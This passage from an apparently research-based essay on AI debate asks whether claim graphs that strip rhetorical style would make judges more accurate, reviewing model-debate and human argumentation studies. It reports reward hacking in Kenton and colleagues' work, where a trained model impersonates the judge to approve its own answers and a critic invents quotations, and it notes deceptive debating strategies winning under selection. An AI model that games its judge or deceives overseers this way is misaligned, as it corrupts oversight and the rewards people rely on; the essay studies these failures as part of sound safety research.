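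The protocol also does little to shorten arguments. Responses were about 9% longer than in ordinary debate because of the field markers, and one ground in the diabetes example is 25 words long. No judge reads the exchange. Wang and Yang wanted agents that agree on an answer to agree on the reasons too, and do not claim that the protocol makes answers more accurate.

StructDebate is closer to what advocates of claim graphs have in mind. *GRASP* introduced this dataset to separate attack and defence from differences in rhetoric and style. It contains 7,000 arguments by five language models on 50 motions. For each motion, the models wrote 40 stand-alone arguments, averaging about 43 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model also debated itself on every motion, producing 250 debates of 20 arguments each. These arguments average about 95 tokens.

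The prompts limited style from the start by calling for two to four sentences in a plain, analytical style with "no rhetorical flourish" and banning metaphors. Each stand-alone argument had to consist of one core claim and one reason. The prompts also assigned every argument an economic, legal, moral, political, social or technological angle, and both sides covered all six. This partly controls the kind of framing that remains after conversion, because neither side could keep the whole debate on its favourite topic.

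The links were added later by an AI model, which read every ordered pair of arguments and rated how strongly the first attacked the second, from 0 to 1. For 40 arguments, that takes 1,560 ratings. The ratings covered attacks but not support, so an argument counts as defended when another argument attacks its attacker.

Asking for plain style did not make the arguments neutral. One argument for requiring police to get a warrant before a search calls the alternative "unilateral street-level discretion" and refers to "coercive state action". Both phrases are loaded, though neither is flowery, and the first is close to jargon.

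The prompts also banned citations and quotations. That matters little for a dataset about ranking arguments, but it would be a serious loss in a debate where the judge has not read the source, because the judge could not check the claims, however well organised they were.

### The argument in four premises

The case for giving judges a claim graph rests on four premises:

1. Style sways judges.
2. Style is not evidence of truth.
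3. The graph removes style.
4. The graph keeps the content.

If all four hold, the judge loses a source of error and nothing else, so accuracy should rise.

The detective debates support the premise that style sways judges, although their manipulations changed content along with style. It would count against the premise if stronger judges reached the same verdict however the debaters wrote. A claim graph would then be unnecessary, but harmless as long as it kept the content.

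If training debaters to win a judge's approval made judges more accurate, that would cast doubt on the premise that style is not evidence of truth. It would not refute the premise, because the training might have taught the debaters to use better evidence. Refuting it would require keeping the content fixed and showing that the side with the truth still sounds better.

The premise that the graph removes style would be in doubt if wording, confidence or framing inside the nodes still changed verdicts. It would also be in doubt if a formula for computing the verdict from a graph rewarded debaters for supplying more nodes or sounding more certain, because length and confidence would then affect the verdict as numerical inputs.

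If judges were less accurate with claims than with speeches, that would cast doubt on the premise that the graph keeps the content. But accuracy could also fall because the speeches' style was a useful sign of who was right. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by turning the graph's claims back into a smooth speech without adding new ones. If accuracy recovered, the prose had been helping; otherwise, the conversion had probably lost content.

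A test in *GRASP* raises doubts about how much content a graph captures. The researchers built attack graphs for 5,717 online debates that people had voted on, added up the scores of each side's arguments, and predicted that voters would find the higher-scoring side more convincing. The predictions were right 49.3% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that structural strength and persuasiveness differ.

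Voters presumably respond to content at least a little, so a graph that captured the content well should have beaten chance. Always predicting a win for the side opposing the motion would have been right in 59% of the 6,967 debates from which the test debates were drawn. The problem may be the graph's edges, which came from a small language model that detects contradictions.

### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much depends on these premises. In every debate, the true side has a content lead, *C*, which is how much better its claims and evidence are, and a style lead, *S*, which is how much better it sounds. Either can be negative. The judge picks the true side if *C* + *S* is greater than zero.

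Both leads vary from debate to debate along a normal curve, independently of each other. The content lead has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The style lead also has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean depends on whom style favours. Accuracy is then

Φ( (*mean of C* + *mean of S*) / √(*variance of C* + *variance of S*) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation.

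| What the judge sees | Mean content lead | Style lead | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect graph | 1 | None | 84% |
| Speeches with neutral style | 1 | Mean 0 | 76% |
| Speeches whose style favours truth | 1 | Mean 0.5 | 86% |
| Speeches whose style favours falsehood | 1 | Mean −0.5 | 64% |
| A graph that loses some content | 0.7 | None | 76% |
| A graph that keeps some style | 1 | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 81% |
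| A graph that does both | 0.7 | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 73% |

Neutral style lowers accuracy even though it favours neither side. In 100 debates, it turns about 13 correct verdicts into wrong ones and about 5 wrong verdicts into correct ones. The losses outnumber the gains because content alone would have given the judge 84 correct verdicts and only 16 wrong ones. The two effects would balance only if style favoured the truth by about 0.41.

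When content favors neither side on average, accuracy is 50% whether or not style is neutral. This was roughly true for the detective judges, who were close to guessing.

In the model, how much content a graph can lose and still improve on the speeches depends on which side style favours. If style is neutral, a graph that removes all style improves accuracy only while the mean content lead stays above 0.71. If style favours falsehood by 0.5, the graph could lose nearly two thirds of the content lead and still be more accurate than the speeches. If style favours truth by 0.5, even a perfect graph is slightly less accurate than the speeches, at 84% against 86%.

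A graph might also raise the content lead by making errors such as Alice's attack on her own evidence easier to see. If that raised the mean lead to 1.2, accuracy would reach 88%, which is more than removing style alone could achieve.

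## Why more persuasive debaters sometimes made judges more accurate

The case for a claim graph assumes that style is no guide to the truth. The main evidence against that assumption comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which found that judges became more accurate when debaters' arguments were selected purely for winning a judge's approval. The implication for claim graphs depends on whether this selection improved the debaters' style or their evidence.

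### A judge who could not read the story

Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. They kept only hard questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, and reduced each to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two language models read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, writing at the same time. The judge read the debate but not the story.

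The debaters could quote the story. Software checked each quotation against the text and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly. Judges were told to trust only verified quotes. A debater could still pick a misleading passage, but judges would see a warning on any invented quote.

The researchers made debaters more persuasive mainly through best-of-N selection. The debater wrote N versions of an argument, and another model, which like the judge had not read the story, picked the one most likely to convince the judge. In some setups, a model also criticised the draft so that the debater could revise it, but this helped less than best-of-N selection. Neither method used the correct answers.

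The strongest experts, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts, produced these accuracies:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap. The human figures come from 21 people who passed a training and screening phase and judged 47 questions. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript and when they could question the experts during the exchange. Asking questions did not make them more accurate in debate.

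Because the human judges saw experts of only one strength, the link between persuasiveness and accuracy rests on model judges.

### Why the right answer gained more

To measure that link, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. The debaters argued both sides of each question, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones.

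When two copies of the same debater meet, their overall strength cancels out. The judge's accuracy then depends only on *G*, the debater's rating with right answers minus its rating with wrong ones:

*judge accuracy* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*G*/400))

Judge accuracy is 50% with a gap of 0, 64% with a gap of 100, and 76% with a gap of 200. If a debater has a gap of 100 and training adds 100 points to both of its ratings, it would beat its old self about 63% of the time. But a judge watching two copies of it would still be right 64% of the time, because accuracy rises only if the gap widens.

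In the tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings had wider gaps. Khan and colleagues then made each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating. GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments, but the pattern also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, so the debaters had not merely learned one judge's quirks.

However, the best predictor of a debater's rating was which language model it used. Stronger models probably understand the story better as well as write better, so the ratings likely reflect both comprehension and persuasiveness. Best-of-N selection separates the two better because the underlying model stays the same, and it also raised judges' accuracy.

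The debaters' use of quotes may partly explain the widening gap. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent or repeat quotes. Selection and revision both increased the number of verified quotes, whichever language model the debater used. A story usually contains more passages that support the right answer than the wrong one. With 16 drafts to choose from, the side with the right answer can keep finding better passages, while the other side runs out of useful ones.

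The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong, and the most common cause was a weak argument from the side with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotes. Better quotes would correct those mistakes. However, the quote counts are averages across both sides, and the tournament did not vary quotes and eloquence separately. A smaller test did find that judges were more accurate with quotes alone than with the usual mix of quotes and prose.

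A less reassuring explanation is that the models were bad at lying. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and adjusted the prompts and the choice of wrong answers to reduce this. All their models had been trained with RLHF, which tends to make models more honest. The researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work as well with deceptive models.

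In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and kept 145 questions on which each model held a steady view. The models then debated one another from both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. The models won more often when defending the view they had given earlier.

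In the quality ratings, however, GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question and preferred the one that went against the model's own view, especially for clarity and relevance. So clearer arguments were not necessarily more successful. The judge may have shared the debaters' views, in which case those sides would have won more often regardless of how well they were argued. None of the questions had a correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether judges are more accurate when debaters argue for what they believe. But it suggests that in other debates, right answers could win more often partly because models are defending what they already believe.

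### Why consultancy went the other way

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive consultants, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. They suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, leaving more room for improvement on wrong ones, where selection could also pick out deceptive approaches.

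Some of this decline is simple arithmetic, because a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time. If consultants win 80% of the time, the judge must be accepting at least 60% of the wrong answers they argue for, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%. For any win rate *p* above one half, the ceiling is 1.5 − *p*. Debate has no such ceiling, since one debater's win is the other's loss.

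The contrast between debate and consultancy is therefore good evidence that an opponent helps judges, but weak evidence about the effect of style. Consultants could also quote the story, and one who chose better quotes for the wrong answer would have misled a judge who heard nothing from the other side. Human judges in consultancy most often went wrong because they failed to get key quotes from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

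### The limits already on style

The debates in the 2024 experiment were free text, but the researchers had restricted their length, since writing more is one of the easiest ways to win on style. Early on, they noticed that revising arguments in response to criticism made them both longer and more successful, and they could not tell whether the improved content or the added length was responsible. So they ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each wrote arguments of about 100, 200 and 300 words on 291 questions. Longer arguments earned higher ratings from the model judge.

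A longer argument can hold more evidence, so this test didn't isolate the effect of padding. The ratings also don't show that length made the judge less accurate, only that it helped debaters win. But Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge was biased enough towards length to prefer longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. In the main experiments, they asked for 100 words per argument, discarded arguments outside a range of about 70 to 150 words, and capped the whole transcript at 900.

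More rounds did not help either. In debates of up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy dropped significantly after the second. Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater arguing for the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the rounds continue.

The finding that persuasive debaters help judges therefore applies to debaters who could not win by writing more and whose invented quotes carried a warning. Nothing limited their fluency, tone or expressed confidence, so the result is some evidence that these did little harm, but it doesn't show that unrestricted rhetoric is harmless. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without it a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right.

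### Selecting whole strategies

Khan and colleagues' method picks the best of a few drafts. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) instead selected the best prompts for the debaters. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters using these prompts argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. In each of 20 generations, the researchers kept the better half of nearly every family and had a language model write variations on those prompts.

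They ran this process with two goals, keeping the debates otherwise identical. Under the persuasion goal, a strategy's rating rose when it beat its opponent. Under the truth goal, two strategies worked as a team, and the team's rating rose when the judge chose correctly. The drop in accuracy from training questions to new ones was up to 13.94% smaller under persuasion, and accuracy on new questions was as high or higher. A smaller drop could come from lower accuracy in training, so accuracy on new questions is more informative.

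Reedi and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.892 between a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy when two copies of it debate. That result comes from a small language model and only 10 questions, and the strategies include a deliberately inept family, for which the researchers kept the losers and discarded the winners. Two inept debaters give a judge little useful information, so including them would produce a strong correlation even if accuracy barely differed among the competent strategies.

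In one run that the researchers describe in detail, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. This need not have reduced accuracy, because a deceptive strategy can help the right answer as much as the wrong one when both debaters use it. But it means that a debater's success can stop being a sign of good reasoning as selection continues.

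### Training against a judge told to ignore persuasion

Training changes a model's weights over many rounds of reward, which gives the model far more opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model supplies the rewards. Reward hacking means earning those rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

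The task was competition mathematics. In the baseline, a model called Alice wrote a solution, and a weaker, fixed judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. In both versions, they told the judge to "ignore persuasive language".

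The instruction was not enough to protect the baseline judge. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. She also posed as the judge or Bob in comments within her solutions, approving her own work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained this impersonation. There was no run without the instruction, so it is unclear how much it helped.

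With Bob in the debate, the judge's verdicts stayed closely tied to the right answers for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers trained her directly on the correct answers. Her accuracy also did not collapse after its peak, which mattered more than the small gain over the baseline, because someone without the right answers would not know when to stop training.

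This result also depended on a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, all of which kept training stable. They believe debaters will exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They also note that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error. A claim graph has the same problem if its nodes are too short.

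Even with the limit, Bob used a mixture of tactics against the standard judge. He either pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or quibbled over the wording of the problem. At 150 words, he turned to bold text and emphatic language. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and put his accusations in capitals. Giving Alice a reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the debate a better source of reward, even though the speeches got worse, with Alice also using capitals and accusatory language.

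Two further tests by Kenton and colleagues bear on whether a judge rewards truth for its own sake. With the correct answers available, they first trained Bob, the critic, to say whether Alice was right, and he learned to do this well. They then rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and he made slow progress. A critic can evidently judge an answer correctly and still struggle to persuade a weaker judge.

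They also tried a structured format without a critic, in which Alice had to break her solution into numbered steps with a character limit on each. They hoped the judge would find small steps easier to check, but accuracy peaked at a lower level than in the baseline and then declined faster. They suspect that following the format distracted the model from the mathematics. Although this setup had neither a claim graph nor a critic, its failure suggests that short, orderly claims do not stop a model from exploiting its judge.

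Other attempts to train or select debaters have had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, work by Wells and colleagues in 2026 made a model's solutions more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the task was easier than theirs and the model could already do it well before training. They also cite a study by Gould and colleagues that is closer to the 2024 experiment because it used best-of-N selection. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting more persuasive critics added little.

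### Whether the judge checks the argument

An argument that informs one judge can mislead another. In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Unlike the judges in the 2024 experiment, this judge could see the whole problem. No debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, and the researchers did not select arguments for persuasiveness.

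The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised it by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the pairs, though the gain for one of them was 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairs. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its statements as claims to check. In the two pairs where it did not help, the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were testimony. With only five pairs, the researchers could not separate the effects of these conditions from those of the models' general ability. Still, the failures show that a critic can reduce a judge's scrutiny. Rebuttals made no measurable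 difference, so the benefit came from the critic's first independent assessment.

In the October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges had much less to check. The debaters had no source text to quote and were told to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric". Human judges' accuracy still rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates, but it did not improve when they heard only a consultant, who was given the same advice about rhetoric. Having an opponent may therefore make rhetorical arguments useful, or at least less harmful. But judges who ignored the debate and guessed again at random would have averaged 50%, so the debates may account for less than the full 16-point gain.

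GPT-5.2 was the only model judge to improve significantly when the researchers gave it no beliefs about the topic beforehand. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Judges in the QuALITY experiments could not have known what happened in the story, whereas large models had probably already learned many of the scientific facts in these debates. Every debater received the same instructions, so the study cannot show whether less rhetoric would have helped.

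### What persuasiveness measures in each study

Judges in these studies sided with debaters and critics for different reasons.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What persuasiveness probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The language model, and selection or revision of its drafts | Mostly evidence and reading skill, with some style |
| Reedi and colleagues | The debaters' strategies | A mixture of reasoning, style and deception |
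| Carro and colleagues (2025) | Whether debaters argued for their own views | The judge's sympathy for a view, or the debater's conviction, more than clarity |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | The pair of models, and whether a critic took part | Reasoning when the judge checks it, authority when it doesn't |
| Kenton and colleagues | Training, with or without a critic | Mostly tricks and style without a critic, and valid criticism mixed with bluffing with one |
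| Carro and colleagues (2026) | The judge, and whether an opponent took part | An unknown mixture of reasoning and rhetoric |

None of these experiments tested how changing only an argument's style affects accuracy. The length test came closest, but longer arguments could also contain more content. The 2024 result is therefore compatible with the case for claim graphs. If the debaters improved mainly by finding better quotes, a graph that attaches verified quotes to its nodes should keep most of the benefit. If they also improved by explaining why a quote mattered, the graph would also need to include those explanations as separate claims.

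## Experiments that took the prose away

### Debates made only of quotes

If persuasive debaters helped judges mainly by choosing better quotes, judges should do well with the quotes alone. Khan and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their 2024 paper. GPT-4-Turbo argued about QuALITY stories, using the best of 16 drafts, in three formats: only quotes, only arguments, or the usual mixture. GPT-4-Turbo also judged all three formats, in both debate and consultancy.

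The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues charted the accuracies but gave no figures in the text, where they wrote only that accuracy was "much higher" with quotes alone than with a mix of the two. They concluded that experts defending a wrong answer can lie more easily without quotes, and that adding any natural language makes those experts more persuasive.

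This is the most direct evidence that prose can make a judge less accurate, but it is weaker evidence about claim graphs. In the quotes-only debates, software marked any invented quote as unverified, so the debaters had much less room to make false claims. The prose may have misled judges through false claims rather than eloquence, and a claim graph doesn't remove false claims. If a debater falsely writes that the captain never left the ship, the graph will keep that claim as a node.

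Removing the debaters' arguments also removed their reasoning. If the right answer depends on combining two passages, a debater limited to quotes can only put them side by side and hope the judge sees the connection. With a claim graph, the debater could state the connection as a claim and link it to both passages.

The mistakes of human judges who saw both prose and quotes suggest how often quotes alone would be inadequate. Khan and colleagues labelled the causes of every wrong verdict, sometimes giving one verdict several labels. In debates, poor quotes from the side with the right answer contributed to 67% of wrong verdicts, while 26% involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotes and 14% involved one that required large inferences beyond the text. Judges of quotes-only debates would probably struggle with the last two kinds of question.

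A claim graph might prevent some of the other mistakes. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence, and in 9% the debate was confusing even for an attentive reader. In another 26%, the side with the right answer had not responded adequately to its opponent. A graph would make an unanswered attack easier to see, which could lead to a better verdict if the debater noticed it in time to respond, but a worse one if only the judge noticed. None of the labels covers being swayed by style. However, the researchers relied partly on the judges' own explanations, and a judge swayed by a confident tone is unlikely to have reported it.

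No humans judged the quotes-only debates. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, so they might not miss the prose much. Yet 56% found longer arguments easier to judge. In a pilot experiment, Khan and colleagues gave people arguments of 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words. Across the pilots and the main experiment, people who read finished debates were right 86% to 92% of the time, so the longer arguments apparently made little difference to accuracy.

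The model judge's result may not carry over to people. In another experiment, people judged debates in which each of two weaker models argued against a copy of itself. Model judges had rated these two models far apart (79 and −60, against 141 for the strongest debater). People were less accurate with both than with the strongest debater, so the link between stronger debaters and more accurate judges isn't confined to model judges, although the questions differed. But people were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, which Khan and colleagues took as a sign that different things persuade people and models.

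Although their judge was most accurate with a different format, they kept the mixture of quotes and arguments for their main experiments because it was more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

### Structured arguments between medical agents

Wang and Yang kept the reasoning but changed its form with their Grounded Debate Protocol, under which AI agents must attach a named medical fact to each claim and take a stance on one another's claims. They compared it with free-form debate on 500 questions from MedQA-USMLE, a dataset in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 499 from MedThink-Bench, which covers ten areas of medicine. Three agents running on Qwen 2.5 72B debated each question. The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 of the MedThink-Bench questions.

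The main measure was how closely agents who agreed on an answer also agreed on the reasons. Software split each response into steps, matched each step with the most similar one in another agent's response, and averaged the similarities. Contradictory steps got the lowest possible score. On a scale from 0 to 1, free-form debate ended at 0.892 on the exam questions and 0.881 on MedThink-Bench, while the protocol reached 0.952 and 0.953. These gaps are large compared with the variation between questions. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 1.43 and 1.62 for Qwen and 1.99 for Llama, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

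Agents that fill in the same form will sound alike, which could inflate the score. Wang and Yang deleted the field labels and recalculated, and the effect shrank by only 6% to 10%. GPT-4o also rated the reasoning of 50 pairs of agents as better aligned under the protocol (4.86 out of 5, compared with 4.50). Still, deleting the labels leaves the short, uniform sentences that the form encourages, and the score correlated only weakly (0.26) with the ratings of medically trained annotators.

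The results on contradictions matter more for claim graphs. For each format and dataset, Wang and Yang examined the 50 correctly answered questions on which the agents' reasoning was least aligned. On the exam questions, the agents relied on conflicting facts in 2 of 50 cases in free-form debate and 12 of 50 under the protocol. On MedThink-Bench, they did so in 1 of 50 and 15 of 50. Wang and Yang think the structured format exposed contradictions that vague prose would have hidden. If so, a claim graph should also help opponents and judges find them. But agents that have to name specific facts also have more chances to get one wrong, so the protocol may have created some of the contradictions.

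Accuracy was lower under the protocol than in free-form debate in all three comparisons, by 2.4 percentage points on each of the two datasets with Qwen and by 6 points with Llama, though none of these differences is statistically significant. Accuracy was also lower when Kenton and colleagues required their mathematics model to use numbered steps, so formats of this kind may make debaters reason somewhat less well.

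Wang and Yang did not measure persuasion, because no agent in the medical debates had to defend a wrong answer and no separate judge read the debates. Their closest measure was the number of agents that adopted the majority answer without giving any reasoning. Among the 50 least aligned cases, this happened in 11 and 15 under free-form debate and never under the protocol. Having to state a ground seems to stop an agent from giving in silently, but it may not help a judge who only reads the grounds.

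### The same evidence in a different order

Mock-jury experiments show how strongly presentation can affect people when the content stays the same. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 prosecution statements followed by 50 defence statements. The students then chose between murder and not guilty by reason of self-defence.

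Only the order of the statements within each side's case varied. In story order, the statements followed the sequence of the original events. In witness order, they followed the sequence of testimony at the trial, so the listener had to piece the events together. The table shows the share of students who voted to convict.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
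| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Convictions fell 47 points, from 78% to 31%, when the defence rather than the prosecution had the advantage of story order. Half of that gap, 23.5 points, is the figure to compare with the 8.6-point shift in the detective debates. Each condition had only about 33 students, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 70 points. Even 25 points would be a large effect for a change that added no evidence.

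To explain the result, Pennington and Hastie propose that jurors turn the evidence into a causal story and then look for the verdict that fits it best. A side's story is easier to build when its evidence comes in story order. The students also rated a side's case as stronger when they heard it in story order, and their ratings depended on how the other side's evidence was arranged.

The result supports removing order, which a claim graph mostly does. When both sides used the same order, conviction rates were close (59% and 63%), so the large swings came from giving one side the better order. But chronological order also helps a listener work out what caused what, and edges marked "supports" and "attacks" don't record causes. A claim graph might therefore leave both sides with something like witness order. The mock trial had no known correct verdict, so it cannot show whether that would make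 judges less accurate.

Judges may also turn a claim graph back into a story. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) reports that jurors summarized evidence as stories rather than as arguments for and against. In one study, twenty students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, three on the legal criteria, and none on a list of pros and cons. They supplied many of the causal links themselves, and those who held the company liable most often gave corporate greed as its motive. A judge reading a claim graph could likewise fill its gaps with assumptions that no debater has stated or can attack. This is more likely in a dispute about what somebody did than in one about a proof.

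### Showing people the graph

Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic's *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (2022) added links without removing any prose, whereas Khan and colleagues removed prose without adding links. The 98 master's students in the study read 16 sets of two to four short arguments and rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 4. All the students saw the text, and 57 also saw a graph of which arguments attacked which. Both groups first had a short tutorial on arguments and attacks.

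The researchers compared the ratings with principles from formal argumentation theory:

- Independence: adding unrelated arguments should not change how the existing ones compare.
- Anonymity: ratings should depend only on an argument's position in the graph, whatever it is about. The researchers tested this both within one set of arguments and between two sets with the same graph.
- Void precedence: an argument that nothing attacks should be stronger than one under attack.
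- Maximality: an argument that nothing attacks should get the top rating.

| Principle | Followed with text only | Followed with text and graph | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 73% | 89% | 0.81 |
| Anonymity within a set | 72% | 91% | 1.19 |
| Anonymity between sets | 25% | 64% | 1.37 |
| Void precedence | 47% | 73% | 0.88 |
| Maximality | 39% | 57% | 0.70 |

The largest improvement was in anonymity between sets, the principle that sets of arguments with the same pattern of attacks should be rated the same way. In one set, two historians disagree about the nationality of a painter's only wife, and a man named Roger claims that the painter had several. In another, two detectives disagree about whether Carla killed someone with a pistol or a knife, and her son says she is innocent. In both, two arguments attack each other and also attack a third, so someone who rates the historians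 equally, and above Roger, should rate the detectives equally, and above the son. People rarely rated matching sets alike until they could see that the graphs were the same.

Judging arguments by structure this way could protect people from style, because phrasing wouldn't affect the rating. It could also make them less accurate. Under anonymity, a good argument and a bad one deserve the same rating if they occupy the same position in the structure. Under maximality, a false claim deserves full marks if the opponent never answered it. Vesic and colleagues themselves suspect that maximality is too strong, since people may have their own reasons to doubt an unattacked argument. The students' ratings moved closer to what a theory prescribes, but they may not have become more accurate.

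A larger study combined a graph with content designed to bias people. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, recruited 1,048 people online and showed each three arguments, in which C attacked B and B attacked A. Some people read arguments about whether it would rain, while others read a version in which B appealed to the common preference for natural things. B argued that you should drink natural water because it is healthier than water made in a laboratory, and C replied that the two are chemically identical. Within each group, some people also saw the graph.

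The researchers expected the graph to help most when the content was biased, much as advocates of claim graphs would, but it made no significant difference with either kind of content. Biased content reduced the odds of people following void precedence by 71%, mainly because they rated the appeal to nature (B) higher, even when the graph showed them an arrow from C to B.

This result is discouraging for claim graphs but not decisive. A technical error left the four groups very uneven, with about 400 people in two and only 116 and 133 in the others. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 197 in each to have a good chance of detecting a small combined effect. The two sets of arguments also differed in subject and plausibility, so the comparison doesn't isolate wording. A faithful claim graph would keep an appeal to nature, because it is a bad reason rather than a feature of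 the wording.

The same people did worse on another principle, simple reinstatement. If B attacks A but C defeats B, A should recover, so it should be stronger than B and no stronger than C. Only 10% to 17% of people gave ratings that fitted this pattern, with or without the graph. In the holiday debate, similarly, the claim about expedited service attacks the claim about the late passport, which attacks going to Bali. A judge who can't follow that chain will miss the point of many rebuttals. Still, A was asserted without a reason in both sets of arguments ("It's not going to rain today"), so people could reasonably call it weak.

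Training may explain why the graph helped in one study and not in the other. Petrović and colleagues gave no tutorial, and their participants finished in 100 seconds on average. *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), which extends the work of Vesic and colleagues, found that a brief tutorial made people follow several of the principles more often. A displayed graph helped again with the original principles but not with new ones, including simple reinstatement. People who were shown no graph did better after working with graphs themselves, especially after drawing one. A judge might therefore benefit more from building a claim graph from the speeches than from receiving a finished one, but would still read all the prose.

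Something similar may be true of models. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* compared four language models' rankings of arguments from plain dialogue with rankings that a formula computed from the hidden graph. Some prompts told the models to reason step by step and write out which arguments supported or attacked which before ranking them. On DebatePedia, this raised the average correlation with the formula's ranking from 0.11 to 0.32, and adding three worked examples raised it to 0.46. On debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the figures were 0.11, 0.31 and 0.35. The more elaborate prompts also made the rankings less sensitive to the arguments' length and position. Some of the gain may come from the reasoning and not from the list of links, and the test measured only agreement with a formula that gave every argument the same base score.

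### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the format and the wording separately while keeping the claims fixed. Doing so would require at least four versions of each debate. Two of Alice's claims about the passport office show how these versions would differ.

| | Plain wording | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The passport office quotes two to three weeks for expedited service, and that excludes delivery. | Let's face facts: the passport office quotes a painful two to three weeks for its so-called expedited service. And, unbelievably, that excludes delivery! |
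| Claim graph | Node 7: The passport office quotes two to three weeks for expedited service. Node 8: The office's figure excludes delivery. | Node 7: The passport office quotes a painful two to three weeks for its so-called expedited service. Node 8: Unbelievably, the office's figure excludes delivery. |

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose questions with known answers, about texts that the judges cannot see.
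2. For each debate, fix a list of claims, the links between them and the verified quotes that support them.
3. Write all four versions from that list. In the persuasive versions, give only one side the persuasive wording, and make it the side with the right answer half the time.
4. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the experiment what each version claims. Discard a debate if an opponent could rebut something in one version that is missing from another.
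5. Show each judge one version of a debate, with the nodes of the graphs in random order, and record the verdict and the judge's confidence. Do this with both people and models.

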